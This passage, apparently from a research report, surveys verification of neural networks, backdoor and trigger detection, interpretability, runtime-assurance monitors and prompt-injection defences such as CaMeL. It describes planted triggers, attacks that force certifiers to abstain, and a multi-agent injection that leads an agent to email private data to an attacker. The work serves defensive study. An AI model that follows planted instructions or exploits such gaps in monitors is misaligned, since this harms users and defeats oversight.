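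| Does a given range of outputs reveal the approximate input? | For every pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a trigger that forces one chosen answer? | There is a trigger such that, for every input, … | Complete for the second level |
| Can some small change alter the answer for any input? | For every input there is a change | At most the second level |
| Can small errors in the weights cause an unsafe output? | There are weights and an input | Outside the ladder |

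A developer can use existing verifiers on the first three questions after some conversion. The question about triggers is harder. A 40-by-40-pixel patch allows 256⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible triggers, and a robustness verifier can check only one at a time. A search could skip most of them, but Wurm proves that, unless the upper levels of the ladder collapse into the lower ones, no procedure can always find the answer with a number of verifier calls that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

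This theorem applies to triggers whose values come from a finite list, such as brightness values. Many backdoor scanners use gradients, so they search over continuous values instead. Wurm gives an example in which such a search returns a trigger that no real input could contain, because it sets a true-or-false input to ½. This might explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but Wurm did not test this on trained networks. It is also unknown whether the continuous version of the problem is as hard as the finite one.

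This result and the cryptographic theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* do not imply each other. The cryptographic theorem is about particular backdoors that a skilled trainer has hidden, while Wurm's result is about the hardest cases of a general question, so many networks may still be easy to check. Wurm's definition also requires the trigger to work on every input in the stated set, but an attacker may be satisfied if it works on 95 per cent of them.

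Errors in the weights create a different difficulty. When the weights are fixed, every expression in the verification problem is linear once it is known which units are on. If the weights can vary too, some expressions multiply unknowns together. For example, two weights in a row turn an input of 1 into w₁w₂, and the condition w₁w₂ = 1 describes a curve instead of a straight line. Wurm proves that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLU, for which certifying robustness is easy, and even if the permitted errors are tiny.

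Weights do change in practice. Radiation can flip bits in an aircraft's memory, an attacker can flip bits deliberately, and analogue chips store every weight with a slight error. Wurm's proof requires some weights to appear in more than one place, as they do in convolutional networks. It is not known how hard the problem is when each weight appears only once, or when only one weight is wrong.

### Noise does not remove the hard cases

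Worst-case results can be misleading if the hard cases depend on exact numerical values. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear optimisation problems, is very slow on some artificial examples, but adding a little random noise to the numbers in those examples makes it fast. One might hope that hard cases for neural networks also become easy when a little noise is added.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) lets an adversary choose a network with weights between −1 and 1, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. The paper shows that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

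The proof again encodes formulas, but only those for which either some choice of true and false values satisfies all m conditions or every choice violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two groups apart is as hard as any problem in NP. In Soltanalian's network, the highest possible output is m/3 for the first group and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise typically shifts the output by no more than about 0.009m, so the answer stays correct with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore be used to tell the two groups of formulas apart quickly.

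### Why trained networks can still be verifiable

These theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a developer only needs one that is fast on their own network, and can choose a network that is easier to verify. Soltanalian's theorem does not rule out efficient verification when the network has few inputs, few unstable units or a helpful architecture, or when training has left large margins. If only 10 units are unstable, meaning that they can switch on or off within the budget, verification requires solving at most 1,024 linear optimisation problems, however many units the network has.

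Training can produce such networks by including the verifier's bounds in the loss, so that gradient descent moves the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight. The classifiers in the table of certified accuracies were trained this way, and the verifier gave a definite result for 93 to 99 per cent of their test images. Small changes to a network can reduce this benefit. Widening the CIFAR-10 network for a budget of 2 made it slightly more accurate but raised the share of undecided images from 6.58 to 14.33 per cent.

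How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it is written. For another set of tasks in the competition, Li and Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that more units were unstable but the outputs stayed exactly the same. The new networks were harder to verify. A supplier who did not want a buyer to verify a network could presumably rewrite it in the same way.

### From a proof to a secure system

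A certificate protects only against the attacks in its specification. A set of images within a given distance is easy to specify but rarely matches what attackers do. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a red traffic light that a network reads as green after a single pixel is turned green, and a speed-limit sign on which someone has altered the digit 3. Both attacks change the affected pixels by far more than a budget of 8 steps allows, and an attacker can carry out the second without access to the image file.

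Researchers can write specifications for physical changes, but so far these cover very little. One group of tasks in the competition concerns a moving camera pointed at objects in a room. The winner solved 99 of the 100 tasks, but the movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another group uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof covers only the slants this network can produce, and someone still has to show that these match the slants that occur in practice.

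A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. If the sign reader has the yellow-note backdoor, the verifier may be able to issue a valid certificate for the wrong answer by proving that the network still answers "speed limit 100" after any small change to a photograph of a stop sign with a note. The certificates against data poisoning address this threat, but they apply to the training procedure, not to a finished network of unknown origin.

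Computer arithmetic creates another gap, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact. A chip rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A network whose scores for two signs are almost equal can therefore give different answers on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed program to check counterexamples, and did not penalise counterexamples that missed the required output by 0.0001 or less. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere.

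Some verifiers include rounding errors in their bounds, as PyRAT does for ordinary processors. A developer can also require a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error, but has to calculate that error for the product's hardware. Accounting for rounding exactly also makes verification harder in theory. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification with limited-precision arithmetic can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

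Finally, an attacker can target the certificates themselves. Certified accuracy measured before release describes only the test images, and an attacker's images may be quite different. A cautious operator therefore computes a new certificate for each input the deployed system receives. When the verifier cannot find a proof, the system abstains and the decision goes to a fallback, such as a human or a slower program.

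Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* how to force such a system to abstain. They planted a backdoor that makes certification fail when the trigger is present, whether or not the network's answer is right. Poisoning 1 per cent of the training data reduced the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. A dishonest supplier could also build the backdoor into a finished network. The attack never produces a false certificate, so the verifier remains sound. But an attacker who puts the trigger on many inputs can overwhelm the human reviewers, or keep a car from using its sign reader whenever the trigger is in view. Lorenz and colleagues adapted several existing backdoor defences to this attack, with little or no success.

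## What research could make networks themselves easier to guarantee?

Including a verifier's bounds in training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. Several other lines of research try to make networks easier for people or programs to check. The important facts about each are the guarantee it would give, the largest system on which it has worked, and the obstacles to further progress.

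### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use readable models for such decisions. She pointed out that a separate explanation cannot match a black box on every input, because then it would compute the same thing and nobody would need the black box. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

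A reviewer can check three rules completely. A backdoor would have to be a visible rule or threshold, and checking robustness takes only arithmetic. If a rule applies to people with more than three previous offences, and an attacker removes two of someone's six offences from the record, four remain and the rule still applies. Poisoned data could still produce a bad rule, but a person could notice it.

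Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly applies to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Rules about single pixels or letters work badly. For photographs, Rudin and others built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, and can show, for example, which stored beak a bird's beak resembles. But an ordinary network computes the resemblance, and an attacker can alter a patch until the network matches it to a beak. Readable models are therefore a strong option for many medical and financial records, but not yet for recognizing road signs.

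The small modules that Berghoff and colleagues proposed in 2020 are a compromise. Developers would look for ways to divide the task while planning the system. They could then train only one module on sensitive data, and replace it if they later had to delete the data. Suppose a verifier proves that no permitted change to a photograph moves the first module's output by more than 0.1, and that the second module's answer stays the same when that output moves by up to 0.15. Together, the proofs show that no permitted change to the photograph alters the system's answer. If the first limit were 0.2, the two proofs would not be enough to show this.

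Today's verifiers can handle modules as small as the networks used for aircraft collision avoidance. But the module that receives the photograph still has 150,528 inputs, and someone has to specify what it should pass on. Berghoff and colleagues proposed modularisation as a general idea but did not test it.

### Networks with few connections

A network whose weights are mostly zero has fewer connections for a person to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such language models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

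The models learned from Python code. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as ending a string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

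The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections in total, so a reviewer looking for hidden functions would also have to check the other 32.

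Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. By reading the circuit, Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this signal. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, for example, but among 200 they give only 0.01. An attack using long lists worked on the complete sparse model and also on ordinary models of similar ability.

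Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. The team also could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published a year later in November 2026, reports the same limit.

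Even within that limit, people can describe only part of such a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if it met three conditions:

- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance.
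- Restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.
- The rule applied to no more than half of the text.

On fresh text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the test reliably, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. That is a large improvement, but the other 85 per cent still lack a reliable description. The test also uses ordinary text, so a weight that matters only when a trigger appears would seem to do nothing.

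Sparse weights can also make a network easier to verify, even if no person interprets them. Xiao and colleagues found in 2018 that image classifiers with more zero weights were much easier to verify exactly. One reason is that fewer uncertain numbers enter each unit's sum, so the bounds on it stay tighter. They showed this only for small classifiers, of the kind used on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Proofs that use an explanation

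An explanation of how a network works might also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a network that takes photographs has far too many possible inputs for this.

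Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. The attention part of the output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so it cannot be worse than the worst of those contributions. The researchers used this to prove that a network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations to check.

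Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check only pairs of numbers:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

A short proof covers inputs in large groups and must use the worst case for each group. Like interval bounds, it may give one quantity two different values at once, which makes the bound too low. Someone who understands how the parts of the network depend on each other can avoid some of these errors and improve the bound without making the proof longer. In the experiments, proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

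No explanation accounts for everything in a network, and what it leaves out looks like noise. In one shorter proof, Gross and colleagues simplified three tables of weights and bounded the error from each separately. The actual combined error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger, so it could not guarantee a useful level of accuracy. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

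The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts to produce compact proofs automatically from crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers. If a layer can stretch an earlier error by a factor K and adds an unexplained error e, the bound after layer l is

εₗ = K·εₗ₋₁ + e

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and about 10 after ten layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features acting together on the same unit. Penalising these interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 80 per cent, but the crosscoder's reconstruction loss rose by 20 per cent.

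*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also gives compact proofs for networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra. But all these proofs concern average accuracy, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. A proven accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. For security, a proof would have to show that the network is right on every input the attacker could use.

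Standard verifiers can also check an explanation of a network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combine a network and the circuit proposed to explain it into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN must then prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ on every input within a set distance of a chosen photograph. Their algorithm removes parts from the circuit one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. On standard image classifiers, they found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits that other methods had checked only on samples. The new circuits are guaranteed against every change within the set distance, but only around the chosen photographs and only for networks that the verifier can handle.

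Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to sparse autoencoders and similar tools for interpreting language models. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens. When a synonym replaces one of the words, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through. In the worst layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replacing one word with a synonym left an average of only 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest autoencoder features unchanged.

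Using the verifier's bounds to train an autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer reduced its certified reconstruction error by about 90 per cent. Still, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were provably robust to synonym substitutions, partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to them. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. The certificates also cover only one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet track all the altered sentences through the whole model.

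### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is looking for explanations of neural networks that are mathematical instead of verbal, but weaker than proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this aim as a combination of mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. An explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A program would use it to estimate how often the network does something, including things too rare for testing to find.

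ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. A disaster happens only if three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million random inputs, whereas observing the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸.

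ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that research, methods that use the models' internals did better than running the models on random inputs. ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has a reasonably short explanation that a program can use to estimate the average output at least as well as random testing does in the same computing time. If that time allows N random tests, the program's expected squared error must be no larger than the variance of the output divided by N. ARC expects much better results on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

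To see how such an estimate works, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the average output after the zeroing step is √(5/(2π)), or about 0.89, which we can calculate without running the unit. ARC's method carries averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next.

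ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this method was more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice, on fully connected networks with wide layers and random weights. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also discusses how such estimates could make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss, as they would in training a network to avoid disasters.

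*ARC's research agenda*, a critique from 2026, counts the result on networks with random weights as the agenda's only concrete result. These networks have not learned anything yet, and trained networks will need different methods. ARC does not expect the same technique to work even for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, because the complicated correlations that the technique leaves out may be the largest.

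In the example with three conditions, a dishonest trainer could plant a trigger that makes all three hold at once on one input in a billion. The true probability would then be about 10⁻⁹, but an estimate based on an explanation that omitted the trigger would still be 10⁻¹⁸, a billion times too low. ARC's principle requires accuracy only on average over randomly chosen questions, and ARC says it does not cover questions chosen by an adversary. Even a correct estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would not protect an operator from someone who already knew a harmful input. To address this, ARC proposes searching for the distribution of inputs that makes disaster most likely and training the model against it.

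In one version of the plan, a program builds the explanation during training, and the estimator does not check whether it is true. That may be acceptable for a company examining its own model, but a buyer who distrusts the supplier would need an explanation they can verify. ARC estimates that providing one would multiply the computing time by the number of parameters, which it does not expect to be feasible.

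*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related objection that the search for an explanation has to cover hidden bad behaviour that contributes nothing to the model's training performance, without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. A backdoor is an example of such behaviour. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers to most such questions than in 2025.

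In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director describes two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and the director gives this less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

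### Predicting what training data will do

A theory that predicted a network's behaviour from its training data could show in advance how much harm a poisoned example might do. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate this for one example at a time. Adding an example z to n others changes the loss on a question q by about

−(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

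Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. For a model that is just a single number fitted to 1,000 values, the method predicts that adding a value 5 above the average will shift the number by 0.005, while the exact shift is 0.004995.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to trace the outputs of a model of this size to passages in its training text. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to relate to the output by meaning rather than by shared words. Influence scores fell to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, which suggests that these models had learned some facts in only one direction.

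An investigator who has seen a backdoor in action could use such scores to look for the documents that caused it. The scores do not give a guarantee, because nobody can bound the error of the approximation for a large network. The method also scores each example separately, so it can miss the joint effects of several examples. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for instance, poisoned lists had no visible effect on ordinary questions until the researchers added clean lists.

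Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with the overall outcome of training. It applies to models in which many different settings of the weights do the same thing. An ideal learner that weighs all settings by probability prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and the learning coefficient λ measures how complex the solution is. A simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50 beats a complex one with a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 200 until n reaches about 180,000. After that the learner switches to the complex one.

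The formula suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If learning the backdoor lowers the loss on each of k poisoned documents by g, the total gain is kg, however much clean data there is. This gain must outweigh a penalty equal to the increase in λ times ln n. Going from 10 million to 200 million documents raises ln n from 16.1 to 19.1, so the attacker would need less than a fifth more poisoned documents. This rough calculation fits the 250-document study, but testing it properly would require measuring how much a backdoor changes λ.

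Researchers have estimated λ in artificial networks with up to 100 million parameters, where they already knew its true value. In language models with a few million parameters, changes in λ helped them identify distinct stages of training. But real training uses gradient descent, which may not arrive at the same solution as the ideal learner. L is also an average over the data, so the theory alone does not limit how a network behaves on a single input that an attacker picks.

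### Removing the cause of fragility

If researchers knew why networks are fragile, they might be able to remove the cause through training. Adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the kind of change the developer has in mind. If the main cause of fragility is interference between features, or a mismatch between the network's concepts and people's, removing it might also protect against stickers and other attacks the developer didn't anticipate. The evidence for either cause is still indirect.

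Reducing interference between features would not fix a bad algorithm. The sparse models' weights leave much less room for interference, but the attack with long lists still worked on them because they count brackets by averaging, which is a poor method. Penalizing interactions between crosscoder features does not help here either, because it changes only the tool that describes the network.

A convincing experiment would reduce the suspected cause without training on adversarial inputs, while keeping the data and ordinary accuracy the same. It would then test the network against adaptive attacks, using several perturbation budgets as well as physical stickers. The network would need to beat the robust accuracy that adversarial training already achieves.

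To provide a guarantee, the new training would also have to raise certified accuracy. It might do so indirectly, if networks without the defect also had larger margins and fewer unstable units.

### Public research programmes

Governments fund some of this work. Cyberagentur (2023), the German government's agency for innovation in cybersecurity, opened a five-year competition in 2023 called Robust and Secure Machine Learning, its largest research programme on AI security up to then. The competition covers data checking, model verification, the integration of models into larger systems, combinations of neural networks and explicit rules, and end-to-end verification. The agency also wants to find the limits of what can be proved.

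Eleven teams submitted short concepts. Cyberagentur's *Focus* (2023) reports that a jury, including members from the BSI and the German armed forces, chose five teams for six months of further planning. Three of these were then to start basic research and build prototypes, and the last remaining team was to test its work in a realistic environment. The basic research had not yet begun by the end of 2023, so the agency had announced only its choice of teams.

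DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception in 2019. It is best known for tools for testing defences, including a public platform called Armory, but it did not produce a general guarantee. A later DARPA programme, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do.

The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025, which had more than 100 contributors, sets research priorities but does not fund them. One priority is systems that meet their specification by design, for example by turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that a program can verify. This would work only for some skills. The document gives the example of a physicist, who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. Other priorities are proofs for systems built from verified parts,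 starting with the hardware, and interpretability tools that find flaws better than behavioural tests do. The document concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

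## Can a sensitive application be made safe around a network that is not?

If nobody can guarantee how a network behaves, engineers can try to guarantee the system around it. They assume the network may output anything, and prove that the other parts will still prevent the worst accidents. Such a proof holds even if the network has a backdoor, so nobody has to find the backdoor.

### A monitor that overrules the network

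Aviation engineers call one version of this approach runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft. A much simpler program, the monitor, checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe envelope, the set of positions and speeds from which a backup controller can still recover. If so, the monitor hands control to the backup. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this design for uncrewed aircraft. F-16 fighters carry a similar system that overrides human pilots. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot, who may have lost consciousness, does not.

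A car shows how the proof works. Suppose a network controls the speed, and a monitor measures the gap to the nearest stationary obstacle ten times a second. The monitor brakes, and keeps braking, whenever the gap is no larger than

D = vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

Here v is the current speed, A is the car's maximum acceleration, and B is the deceleration the brakes can achieve on this road. T is the longest possible time between one check and full braking triggered by the next. At 72 km/h, v is 20 metres per second. With A = 3 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, D is 10 + 0.4 + 46.2, or about 57 metres.

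If a check finds a gap larger than D, the car can still stop in time even if the network accelerates as hard as possible until the brakes take over. So if the next check finds a gap of D or less, the car still has room to stop. A car that starts with enough room to stop therefore never hits the obstacle. This argument does not depend on the network's weights, training data or input.

It does depend on A, B and T. On an icy road where B is really 2, a car that begins this manoeuvre at 57 metres would hit the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

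### When the monitor relies on the same camera

The proof also assumes that the measured gap is right. If the monitor gets the gap from the network that processes the camera images, a sticker that hides an obstacle from the network also hides it from the monitor. Radar or a laser scanner is a better source for this measurement because it can measure distance without recognising objects, although an attacker may be able to interfere with those sensors too.

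Misread stop signs are harder to guard against. If the sign reader mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit of 100 and the road ahead is clear, the braking monitor does not intervene and the car drives into the junction. A monitor for stop signs would need a separate way to detect them, because a second copy of the sign reader would make the same mistake. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the one-pixel attack on a red traffic light potentially unsafe if there is no fallback, but a fallback would need its own evidence that the light is red.

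A stored map of stop signs could supply such evidence, though it becomes outdated when someone moves a sign. Context also helps against an attack described in BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, in which someone projects a traffic sign onto a wall or shows it on an electronic billboard. The camera records an ordinary sign, so even a network that has no adversarial inputs could treat it as real.

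Runtime assurance therefore suits applications in which harm depends on a few quantities that a simple device can measure. In medicine, a monitor could cap the hourly dose from a network-controlled insulin pump, but it could not detect that a network has missed a tumour, because checking for that is the same task as reading the scan. A simple monitor cannot check face recognition for the same reason. Berghoff and colleagues suggest having a border guard supervise several automatic gates, since an attack that fools the network may be obvious to a person, and adding sensors that could detect fake faces or fingerprints.

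The fallback must itself be safe. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup controller must be able to fly it. An attacker may also trigger the fallback, for example by making a car brake for an obstacle that does not exist.

### Several networks instead of one

Another old method is redundancy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. If three sign readers each misread one sign in 100, independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 signs.

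Attacks transfer between networks that learn similar features, so the networks' failures under attack are not independent. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary attacks designed for one network worked on a newly trained one about half the time. Suppose a sticker fools the sign reader it was designed for and has an even chance of fooling each of the other two. It then fools the majority 75 per cent of the time. If the car acts only on a unanimous answer and otherwise slows down, the sticker succeeds 25 per cent of the time. An adaptive attacker would do better by designing the sticker against all three networks at once.

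Berghoff and colleagues recommend using networks of different designs, trained on separate data, and raising an alarm and switching to a safe fallback state when they disagree. They present this as intuition and expect it only to lower an attacker's chances of success. There is more reason to expect a camera and a radar to fail independently, since a printed pattern that fools a camera need not affect a radar echo. But radar cannot check a camera's reading of a speed limit sign, because it cannot read the printed number.

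### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Language-model agents need a similar separation. An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees. It therefore proposes restricting agents so that once they have read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action.

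Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, puts this into practice in three steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out.
2. When the program needs to process untrusted data, it calls a quarantined model that cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

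Suppose a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and one applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger. The planning model wrote the program without reading the record, so the instruction cannot add a step to it. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

Untrusted text can still change the values that the program handles. If the program takes Julie's address from an email, an attacker may be able to replace the address, so a policy has to stop the program from sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. The applicant could also get the quarantined model to write a flattering summary. A policy about recipients would not prevent that.

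CaMeL also depends on a trustworthy planning model. In Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the trigger was a file path in the user's own request. A planning model with such a backdoor could write the attacker's command directly into the program, and only the policy could then block it.

### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded.

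Later results are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may partly explain the low completion rate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial tasks shared by several agents. The task success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. The planning model has to anticipate the whole task before seeing any data, and stronger models seem to be better at that.

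Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if CaMeL protects every agent. In their version of the job-applicant example, one agent fetched the records, a second summarised them and a third sent messages. The second agent included the summary in its instructions to the third. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as a trusted request and emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL-protected agents with a source of untrusted data, provided the agents can pass on what they read.

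The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with separate channels. On the industrial tasks, separating the channels lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points.

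Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, since the planning model must write a program for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write branches in advance for many possible situations. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo, and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The separation still prevents an attacker from adding a branch, but the attacker can influence which one the program takes. For example, if the program includes a step that closes cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can lead the agent to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues tried using a second model to check the output of the model that reads the screen, but an advertisement with specially altered pixels could make that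 output look plausible to the second model too.

Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have tested most defences of this type only against fixed lists of attacks. The twelve defences broken in 2025 had looked strong under the same kind of testing. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each action against a set of rules. Progent had reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they used a single handmade attack and a weak language model. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves shown that CaMeL can leak information indirectly through side channels, such as whether a certain action takes place.

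### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

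The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model consists of the laws of motion and the limits A, B and T, its specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, and its proof takes a few lines. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same three components for systems that manage power grids or assist in medical research, where each is far harder to produce. They rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank near the top. Their scale for specifications runs from having none to having a complete description of everything people want.

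The main objection is that nobody can check the world model and the specification well enough. A proof about how a car behaves on dry asphalt doesn't apply on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that physics alone does not supply. A specification that forbids harmful advice would have to settle borderline cases that people disagree about.

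One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least

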